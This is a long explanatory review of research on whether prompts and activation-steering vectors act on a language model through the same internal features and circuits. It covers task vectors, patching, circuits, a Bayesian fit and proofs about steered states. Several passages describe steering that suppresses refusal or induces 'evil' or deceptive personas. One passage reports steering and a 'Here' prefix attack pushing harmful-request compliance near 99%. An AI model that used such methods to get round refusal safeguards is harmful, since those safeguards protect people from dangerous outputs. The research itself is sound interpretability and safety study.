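# Whether prompting and activation steering converge on the same downstream features and circuits

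## What it means for a prompt and a steering vector to share a mechanism

Prompting and activation steering both change what a large language model does without retraining it. In prompting, the user puts an instruction or a few worked examples before the question. In activation steering, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at a chosen layer while the model processes its input, and the remaining layers compute from the altered state. Both methods can make a model refuse a request, translate a word or change its tone. Whether they do so through the same internal mechanism affects how far steering experiments generalise. If the two methods converge on the same mechanism, a steering vector acts on parts of the model that prompts already use, and findings about one method carry over to the other. If not, a steered model may be doing something that no ordinary text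 would make it do.

### One task done two ways

Researchers have induced a model to name a country's capital both with a prompt and with a vector. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave LLaMA 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, bare queries such as "France →", which don't indicate that the answer should be a capital. The model answered 17% of them correctly. When example pairs of countries and capitals preceded the query, accuracy rose to 86%. The researchers then removed the examples and overwrote the model's state at one position in one middle layer with a state saved from a run that had contained examples. With this saved state, which they call a task vector, accuracy was 84%.

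Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by adding a vector, which is closer to steering proper. Their function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few selected attention heads during prompted runs. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the country-capital vector produced the right answer for 83.2% of queries given without examples, counting only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but adding the vector at layer 9 of 28 made it mention Amsterdam instead.

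There are three kinds of run to compare. In a prompted run, the text includes a request for the behaviour. In a steered run, an added vector replaces the request, and a baseline run has neither. The prompted and steered runs start from different text but both end in "Amsterdam", so their computations have to become alike somewhere in between, at least in whatever determines the answer.

### Inside the model

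A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the state at the last position after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

where m_ℓ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a_ℓj is the output of its jth attention head. After the final layer, a decoder turns the state into a probability for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This is also why steering can work at all. A vector added by hand reaches the later layers in the same form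 as the output of any earlier component.

An MLP processes each position separately, and only attention heads move information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues divide each head into two parts that can be studied independently. The QK circuit determines where the head attends by comparing a query from the current position with keys from the available positions. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

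An instruction at the start of a prompt can influence the answer at the end only through attention heads. Reading heads are the heads that carry information from the instruction or examples to the position where the answer appears. A steering vector does not need these heads to reach that position, because the experimenter can add it there directly.

Once the model has the information about which operation to apply, it still has to apply it, for example to get from the Netherlands to Amsterdam. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) observed this step in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* by applying the final decoder to the state after every layer. When they asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, "Poland" was the top candidate up to layer 18. The MLP in layer 19 then added a vector, and "Warsaw" became the top candidate. They inserted the same MLP output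 in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a nonsense string that repeated "table mug free China", and "Beijing" became the top candidate. The effect was partial. Across all countries, the correct capital moved on average from about tenth place to third, and came first 21.3% of the time. In the larger GPT-J, the effect on capitals was weaker. Still, the experiment illustrates an execution stage, in which the model applies an operation to an argument, as distinct from the reading stage that determines which operation to apply.

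### The steering equation and where the vector comes from

Steering in its standard form is one line:

h ← h + αs

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, s is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. The experimenter also chooses the positions where the vector is added, which may be a single token or every token of the prompt and the response.

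The usual recipe for s is difference-in-means. One runs the model on a set of prompts P that go with the behaviour and a set Q that do not, records the state at the same layer and position each time, and subtracts the averages:

s = mean of h over P − mean of h over Q

For capitals, P could hold queries with an instruction to name the capital, and Q the same queries without it. What the two sets share, such as the country names and the format, largely cancels. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built a refusal vector this way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), another recent example, adds a unit-length vector at layer 40 at every token position. It uses a control run with α = 0 to measure any drift between the model weights used for steering and the serving software that produced the original responses.

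In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used classifiers to adjust a model's activations during generation, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which replaces optimisation with a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the activations of a new run. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. Difference-in-means uses two datasets instead of one pair of prompts and subtracts their average activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with activations from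 the final token.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports tests on three instruction-tuned models in which only the source of the activations used to build the steering vector changed. Steering success varied substantially, and the best vectors came from states in which the model was about to produce the behaviour. A vector taken from prompted runs at that point already contains the reading heads' output. Some similarity between prompted and steered states at the injection layer is therefore guaranteed by construction, so it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

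### Features, patches and circuits

The residual stream of a model like GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions. A single dimension seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise, because the model has more things to represent than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to separate what the dimensions mix together. Its encoder converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers f_i, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, h ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i, where b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists with many non-zero entries. Each direction d_i is an SAE feature, and f_i measures how active it is. Many features respond to something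 nameable, such as a topic or a language. For the capital task, one would compare the features active at the answer position in the prompted and steered runs. The rebuilding is never exact, so the two runs may also differ in the part that the features miss.

Even if a prompt and a steering vector activate the same features, the model may not use those features to produce its output. Activation patching tests whether it does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre run, repeats the Colosseum run with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation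 is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results. If an answer needs two components together, damaging either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component can produce the answer alone, restoring one is enough and damaging one has little effect. Language models do have such backups, and in the work that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss, they made up for about 70% of the loss when the main component failed. If steering still works after a head is removed, the steering vector may therefore be acting through other components, or a backup may have replaced the head.

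A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. To find one, Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with attention blocks and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They estimate what patching each edge would do to the output, keep the edges that matter most, and fix all the others at their baseline values. The score for the result is its faithfulness:

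faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The measure m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the steered and unsteered next tokens, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the case in which no edge carries the steering effect. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone recovers the whole effect, and Cheng and colleagues accept 0.85. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that researchers usually don't show that a circuit is the smallest one that would suffice. Two circuits for the same behaviour can differ only because of how the search went.

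### Three hypotheses

The competing answers differ mainly in where they place the merge point, which is the earliest layer and position from which one can swap prompted and steered activations without changing the result.

The early-merging hypothesis holds that the vector puts the residual stream into roughly the state that a prompt would have produced, and that the two runs proceed alike from just after the injection layer. Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which prompts and steering vectors both shift the model's belief in one underlying concept, suggests this. Evidence from prompting alone also lends it some plausibility. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) fitted simple geometric maps from a model's states under one prompt to its states under another. Shifting all the states by one fixed vector, as steering does, or rotating and rescaling them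 together, explained much of the difference. But only a more flexible linear map came close to recovering the arrangement of inputs that the new task required.

In **late joining**, the steered run bypasses the reading heads, including any above the injection layer, and joins the prompted run's computation at the execution stage. Hendel and colleagues similarly divide the computation into a part that condenses the examples into a vector and a part that applies the vector to the query. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers. They conclude that the vector triggers computation in later layers, since a vector that simply contained the answer should work as well in late layers as in middle ones. For capitals, that computation could be the kind of lookup that Merullo and colleagues observed.

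The steered run might also reach the same output without the components that the prompted run depends on. For example, the country-capital vector decodes on its own to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so it could work partly by directly raising the scores of city names. Todd and colleagues tested this with a substitute vector that matched only the hundred most likely words in that decoding. It reached 58.1% on bare queries, with wide variation between trials, against 83.2% for the real vector. Some of the effect may well come from raising these scores, but a general preference for capitals cannot by itself select Amsterdam for the Netherlands.

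A steering vector could also change the output through a pathway that the model was not using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen when activations are patched along one direction, and steering also pushes them along one direction. A disconnected direction varies from input to input, but the next weight matrix cancels it, so it has no effect. A dormant direction would affect the output but hardly varies in normal use. A patch along the sum of the two carries the variation of the disconnected direction into the dormant one, which changes the output. In one of their experiments, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts, such a patch in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer gave −8% on the same measure, meaning no cut at all. Checking that a steering vector is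 of ordinary size would not rule out this problem, because an edit can open such a pathway without exceeding the scale of natural states (*Whose Effect Is It?*). The implications are disputed. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this sort can still be meaningful, and even the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine has a larger effect than patching the whole state at its site.

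The hypotheses make different predictions for each kind of measurement:

| Hypothesis | SAE features | Attention heads | Patches between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early merging | The same features respond from just after the injection layer | Disabling a head above that layer harms both runs about equally | Exchanges leave the answer intact from just after the injection layer |
| Late joining | Features differ at first and match from the execution stage on | Disabling the reading heads harms the prompted run and spares the steered run | Exchanges leave the answer intact only from a later layer |
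| Separate route | Features differ until close to the output | Disabling components that the prompted run needs, execution stage included, spares the steered run | Exchanges disturb the answer until close to the output |

The same hypothesis need not hold in every case. A vector for capitals could converge with the prompt's computation in late layers, while one for politeness could do so in early layers. A large α could also activate a pathway that a small α does not.

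### Three traps in the comparison

The model's output depends only on the state after the last layer. If the prompted and steered runs give the same next-token probabilities, their final states must agree in everything the decoder uses, even if they reached those states differently. Similarity that rises towards the last layer is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism. Similarity in early layers can also mislead, because the prompt has hardly altered the state yet. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how much a change of prompt alters the state at the final input token, in three language models and three models that also take images. The change was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and grew almost steadily to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. The layer at which agreement begins and the components that produce it can distinguish a shared mechanism from separate ones. The comparison should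 use each run's difference from the baseline, since the raw states also share everything that comes from the query.

Longer responses are harder to compare than a one-word answer such as "Amsterdam", because generated text becomes part of the input for every later token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered OLMo 3 7B towards refusal only at the last token of the prompt. The model wrote "Sorry" and kept refusing without further intervention. By then, "Sorry" was itself working as a prompt. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the altered internal state or the text sustains the behaviour. Agreement between two runs late in a response could come entirely from the words they share.

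The remedy is teacher forcing: the experimenter feeds the same response tokens to both runs and compares the activations token by token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, define the effect of a prompt in this way. They generate a response y′ from the steering prompt x′, run the model on that response after x′ and again after the original prompt x, and subtract:

Δ = A(y′ after x′) − A(y′ after x)

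where A stands for the activations at a given layer. Cheng and colleagues do the same for steering, with one response passing through the steered and the unsteered model, and count only the positions where the two would choose different next tokens. Teacher forcing has a price. A baseline run that has to continue from "Sorry" has already received part of the behaviour, so the measured effect may come out too small. Cheng and colleagues guard against this by repeating the analysis with the unsteered model's own responses.

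The two interventions also differ in how long they last. A prompt leaves a key and a value for each of its tokens in every layer. Each newly generated token attends to all of them, as Wu (2025) describes in *On representation steering*. A steering vector is a single addition at one layer in the middle of the network. Its effects also persist, because later tokens can attend to the positions it altered, but only in layers above the injection point. Many methods add the vector again at every generated token, which makes up for some of the difference, but they still add it at only one layer. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that steering at a single layer can fully reproduce a prompt only if the prompt contributes nothing further in the layers after that one.

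Patching has the same asymmetry. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte copied one layer's state from a run with prompt B into a run with prompt A, later layers could still attend to the tokens of prompt A, so the patched run was not equivalent to running prompt B. How much this matters probably depends on the task. Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the task vector of a conflicting one. The model performed the inserted task 77% to 95% of the time, even though it could still attend to the examples. These tasks had one-token answers, such as capitalising a letter. Over a long response, each new token attends to the prompt again, so a prompted run may diverge from a run that received its vector only once, even if both began with the same mechanism.

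## What matching behaviour can and cannot show

The simplest way to compare a prompt with a steering vector is to look only at the model's outputs. This needs no theory of the model's internals and can cover many behaviours and strengths. Bigelow and colleagues made an unusually precise comparison of this kind in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They varied the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of a steering vector together, and described all the results with one equation.

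### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

The equation treats the model as if it were weighing two possibilities. Either a latent concept c applies, such as a psychopathic persona, or its complement c′ does, which covers every other way of answering. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the concept after a prompt x:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, which is how strongly the model favours the persona before processing any examples. The second is the evidence in the prompt. On this account, examples change the evidence and steering changes the prior.

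To model the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that each example answer that contradicts a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All their examples give the persona's answer, so only the log-likelihood of c′ falls, and the evidence should grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from extra examples, Bigelow and colleagues replace N with N^k, with k between 0 and 1.

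The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations and these directions barely overlap. If a logistic classifier can read the concept from the hidden state, the log-odds rise in a straight line as the state moves along the concept's direction. A vector of strength α then shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the input, which is why the authors call it a change of prior. Together the two terms give

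L = b + aα + γN^k

where L is the log-odds of the persona's answer, b is its value with no examples and no steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets how much the examples count. (The paper writes m for the strength and 1 − α for the exponent.)

The probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. While L is far below zero, more examples raise it without much visible effect on the answers. Around zero the same increase changes the probability a great deal, and after that the curve flattens out near 1. Positive steering gives L a head start, so the model reaches the steep part with fewer examples. The switch comes where L = 0, at

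N* = (−(b + aα) / γ)^(1/k)

Take b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration:

| Examples | L, unsteered | Probability | L, α = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

Steering with α = 1 moves the switch from 16 examples to 4, and α = −1 moves it to 36. At α = 1, the vector always adds 2 to the log-odds, which raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples and by 38 points with four.

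### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five sets of 1,000 questions, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether a given statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half, so that a general preference for "Yes" would not be mistaken for the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers added the vector at layer 12. They tested every combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged each over 100 random example sequences. They fitted the equation's four parameters to these 725 averages for each persona.

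At steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B. Predicted and measured switch points correlated at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. The fit was looser, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

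That is a lot of data for four parameters to describe. The test was fairly lenient, though, because each round of fitting left out only two or three neighbouring strengths and usually had data from both sides of the gap. The equation also describes averages better than individual prompts, and it holds only for moderate steering strengths, from −3 to 3 for the first three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. Far outside those ranges, answers drifted towards 50% even after very long prompts, with the vector cancelling the effect of the examples instead of adding to it.

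One side experiment does not fit the theory well. If examples only add evidence and do not change the concept's direction, a steering vector extracted from prompts with many examples should resemble one extracted from prompts with none. But the similarity dropped abruptly with just one example, and the many-example vectors steered less well at equal length. The paper does not explain this result.

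### Traits match, public figures do not

Yes-or-no questions ask little of a steering vector. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting and steering on free text for 50 behaviours. Their prompt for Llama 3.1 8B was a single line, "You are", followed by a description of the persona. Their steering vector was a difference-in-means from five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for the opposite or something neutral, each paired with 20 questions. They added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the trait:

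| Behaviours | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions but cannot supply facts. In their view, a Marie Curie vector changes the style of an answer without making the model retrieve her biography.

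The way the experimenters made the vector may explain much of the low score. To speak as Curie, a model has to mention radium in answer to one question and Warsaw in answer to another. Averaging over 20 questions keeps what the activations have in common and dilutes what is specific to one question. The experimenters then add the same vector at every token, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect differs from token to token. With a prompt, later tokens can also attend back to the name whenever the answer requires a fact. A low score therefore shows that the vector carries less information than the prompt, but the information it does carry could still act through the same mechanism.

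The near-tie on personality is less reliable than the gap on public figures. The trait score doesn't measure text quality, which Bas and Novak scored separately. Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT model. (The paper calls the GPT model both GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and one caption names the Llama baseline as Llama-2-70b.) Both methods were also basic, with one prompt template and one steering layer for all 50 behaviours, so a better prompt could easily erase the three-point lead on personality but probably not the 38-point deficit on public figures.

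In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter score. They rated the target concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4 and took the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. They also tuned the steering strength for each concept. For broad personality targets such as autonomy, a difference-in-means vector in Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.58 and an instruction scored 2.46. So steering can match a plain instruction without ruining the text, although adding three examples to the instruction raised its score to 3.25.

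When the target was exact wording, such as using the term "self-authored", the same kind of vector scored 0.08, while the instruction scored 3.36. Even a vector trained on preferred and rejected answers scored only 0.86. Using a given term requires no biographical knowledge, so Bas and Novak's distinction between dispositions and facts is probably too narrow. A constant vector seems to work poorly whenever particular words have to appear at particular points.

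### Why additive effects do not identify a mechanism

Even if steering and prompting matched perfectly and their effects added up exactly as in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, this would not establish that they share a mechanism. The log-odds between "Yes" and "No" are the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words, which the decoder computes from the final residual stream in a nearly linear step. Contributions from different components therefore add up in the log-odds whether or not they come from the same mechanism.

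Suppose the reading heads carry the influence of the examples and raise the score difference by γN^k, while the steering vector acts through components that don't carry that influence and raises the same difference by aα. The total is then b + aα + γN^k, even though the two routes share only the decoder. The sigmoid is not further evidence of a shared mechanism, because converting log-odds into a probability always applies a sigmoid.

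Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a model in which this is easy to see. It has no attention heads at all, only a stored vector h for each context and a linear decoder W. Steering it gives the scores

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

so the log-odds between any two tokens change by a fixed amount per unit of α, whatever the context. They proved that the probability of the target concept rises along a sigmoid-like curve as the strength increases. The model is artificial, since each context contains only one concept and each concept is a separate set of tokens. But it has no reading heads for a steering vector to share, and steering it still produces the constant shift and the S-shaped curve.

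A shared mechanism also doesn't have to produce additive effects. If the examples in the prompt and the steering vector drove the same components, and those components saturated, the combined effect would be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Finding that the effects are additive narrows down how the two influences combine, but not where in the model they do so.

Bigelow and colleagues say their result reveals "a common Bayesian mechanism". Much of their argument is about what the model computes, and the evidence for that part is good. They derived the additive effect and the switch points from the theory and then found both in four models. An account in which examples and steering vectors both change a single belief is also simpler than one with two unrelated mechanisms. They do not claim to have found the components involved. They ask whether the model weighs evidence in layers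 before or after the one where the steering vector acts, and whether belief is confined to the few layers where steering works. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a later paper that builds on their account, describes prompting and steering as changing the log-odds "through orthogonal routes", which is compatible with separate mechanisms.

### Equal answers with different futures

A stricter behavioural test is to give both runs the same new input after they reach the same answer. In the worked example, a steered run with 4 examples and an unsteered run with 16 are both at 50%. With 12 more examples each, the equation predicts 88% for the steered run and 78% for the unsteered one, because each further example counts for less in the longer prompt. So even on Bigelow and colleagues' account, the same answer can come from different states.

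In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with coin tosses. The prompt listed 16 tosses and the model predicted the next one. They computed a vector, the difference in activations between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it once, at the last few positions of a record. In Llama-3.1-8B this changed the prediction about as much as a real difference between records did. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained, compared with 42% of the effect of a real difference. In Qwen3-8B the figures were at most 24% and 43%. A neutral passage of the same length did not weaken the vector's effect in either model, so the new evidence was what weakened it.

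Li and colleagues suggest that the model keeps no count of past evidence and re-reads the text for each prediction. A vector added once gives the model no text to re-read. This would fit late joining, with the vector standing in for the output of the reading heads until those heads process new tosses, but a separate route could produce the same result. The pattern did not hold in Qwen3.8-27B, where the vector's effect lasted at least as long as a real record's. This may be because three quarters of that model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, but the model also differs from the other two in size and generation.

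Bigelow and colleagues kept their vector in place while the model read the examples, so the one-off addition does not directly test their equation. When Li and colleagues also kept the vector in place, the shift in log-odds stayed constant in Llama-3.1-8B as the model read more tosses, as the equation requires. In Qwen3.8-27B the shift grew with the number of tosses, so the effects of the vector and the tosses did not simply add together.

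They also asked for a second output, the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the one-off vector at 16 positions reproduced the full effect of a real record on the next-toss prediction but only about half of its effect on this estimate. Two runs can therefore match on one measured output and still differ on a closely related one.

Behavioural tests like these can show that two states differ, but not which components produced them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) goes further by testing whether an activation copied from the correct prompt, at one token and one layer, is enough to account for successful steering. Fitting the additive equation before and after disabling the reading heads would test it more directly. γ should fall towards zero, and a should also fall if the vector works through those heads but stay the same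 if it bypasses them. Disabling the later components that the prompted run needs would then distinguish a vector that joins the prompt's route later, where both a and γ fall, from one that takes a separate route, where only γ falls. Backup components could make either result harder to interpret.

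## Proofs about whether steering can reproduce a prompt's effect

Behavioural tests compare one prompt with one vector at a time, so a mismatch may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong prompt. A proof can cover every possible prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce. Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved that changing the state of one existing token can give an attention head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given it. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the whole residual stream at a token position, while the second concerns only the output of one attention head.

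### Why no prompt gives exactly the steered state

A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and together these points take up no volume. Mishra and colleagues call the space between them holes. A randomly drawn vector will move a state into a hole with probability 1, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability 1 of not being on a list of a million numbers written down beforehand.

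But experimenters compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, not at random, so a vector might happen to point from one prompt's state to another's. This always happens when the sets P and Q contain one prompt each, because adding the difference to the state of Q's prompt gives h_Q + (h_P − h_Q) = h_P, the state that P's prompt produces. The theorem for difference-in-means vectors therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. It also assumes that prompt lengths vary and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Prompts for chat models often break the last condition because they share formatting tokens, but the proof can probably be adapted.

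To prove the theorem, the researchers define a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖h′(Θ) − (h(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

Here h is the state of the prompt being steered, v is the steering vector, and h′ is the state of some other prompt that might match the result. g is zero only if the match is exact. If the MLPs use a smooth activation function such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, so a single example of weights with g > 0 rules out the first case. Mishra and colleagues construct such examples by hand, in the simplest case by switching off everything except the token and position embeddings. The probability of an exact match is therefore 0 when the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian or a similar distribution.

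The method comes from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state, and that this still holds after a finite number of gradient-descent steps. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately. His proof does not cover the common practices of clipping gradients and using low-precision updates during training. But when he compared large sets of prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models, he found no two with the same state, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few matches, mostly in deeper layers.

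Mishra and colleagues also considered a vector chosen to make a steered state match a prompt's state at one position. If the experimenter adds the same vector at the next position, the two states almost surely differ there.

### What an exact mismatch leaves open

This is a very strict standard. The theorem for random vectors applies at any length, even to vectors too short to change a single word of the output. Two prompts that ask the same thing, such as "Name the capital of France" and "What is the capital of France?", also almost surely produce different activations, but that doesn't mean the model finds Paris in two unrelated ways. Early merging and late joining require agreement only in what the later layers use, so the theorem does not rule out either.

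The theorem also doesn't establish how far a steered state is from the nearest prompt's state. If prompts could be any length, their states might take up no volume and still come arbitrarily close to every steered state, just as fractions take up no length on the number line but come arbitrarily close to every real number. With a finite context window, there is some smallest distance, but the proof gives no value for it. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

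Identical later behaviour also needs a looser definition. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities as well, at least in exact arithmetic. "Identical" can therefore only mean that two runs produce the same words, or probabilities so close that the difference doesn't matter. Different internal states can produce the same words. In a side experiment, Mishra and colleagues put a steered response into the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless write in a figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which goes beyond what they proved.

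Their main experiments measured distances in the instruction-tuned versions of three small models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. One steering vector suppressed refusal and another induced an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. The researchers tried to reconstruct a prompt from the steered activations with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations, because even the nearest token's activation was far away. When the researchers accepted the nearest tokens anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths, and the model then answered with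 no sign of steering.

This is weak evidence that no prompt could imitate the vector. SipIt looks for a prompt of the same length as the original, so it can replace words but cannot add an instruction. At the first position, the only candidates are single tokens with no earlier text. Recovering the original prompt mainly suggests that the vector moves a state less than changing a token does.

The other main experiment allowed longer prompts. The researchers put up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, and fed the same steered response to both the prompted and the steered run. In Llama, 32 or 64 examples often overcame refusal, but each increase in examples moved the prompt's activations further from the steered ones, so the prompt with no examples was the closest match. In Qwen and Gemma the distance also rose, but only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude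 that examples and steering work by different means, contrary to the Bayesian account that unites them.

Total distance cannot support that conclusion, because examples also change a state in ways unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves a state 3 units along the direction that controls refusal. Suppose also that examples move it the same 3 units, plus 4 units at right angles to that direction, because they add new topics and lengthen the text. The prompted state is then 4 units from the steered state, while the baseline is 3 units from it, even though the prompt and the vector had the same effect on refusal. Comparing only movement along the refusal direction would avoid this problem.

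A comparison of steering with a simple text attack, which forces the response to begin with "Here", gives better evidence for a practical gap. On 572 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% normally, 92.8% under the text attack and 99.0% under steering. For a version trained to withstand disturbances of its activations, the rates were 0%, 0% and 91%. The score counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as compliance. Steering thus worked on a model that resisted this text attack, but the attack used only one fixed opening word, so the result is weak evidence about all possible prompts.

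### Different vectors with the same effect

Later layers may also ignore part of the difference between two states. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to steering vectors. For small strengths, adding αv changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) records how strongly each score responds to each dimension of the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

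J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. Multiplying v₀ by any number gives another equivalent vector. No test based on outputs can then determine which of these vectors is the one that represents the behaviour, and in this sense the steering vector is non-identifiable.

A prompt and a steering vector could therefore move an activation in different directions and still have the same effect on all later computation, so low similarity between the two directions would not prove that the mechanisms are separate.

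The extent to which real models allow such differences is uncertain. J has more rows than columns because there are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the stream, so Jv₀ = 0 may have no solution except v₀ = 0. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and truly equivalent vectors would need to have the same effect on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert directions indirectly, from how much activations vary across 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions varied appreciably. But a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output strongly, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian.

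They also added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting text almost the same for these traits, with average differences of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. However, a random perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the raw next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did.

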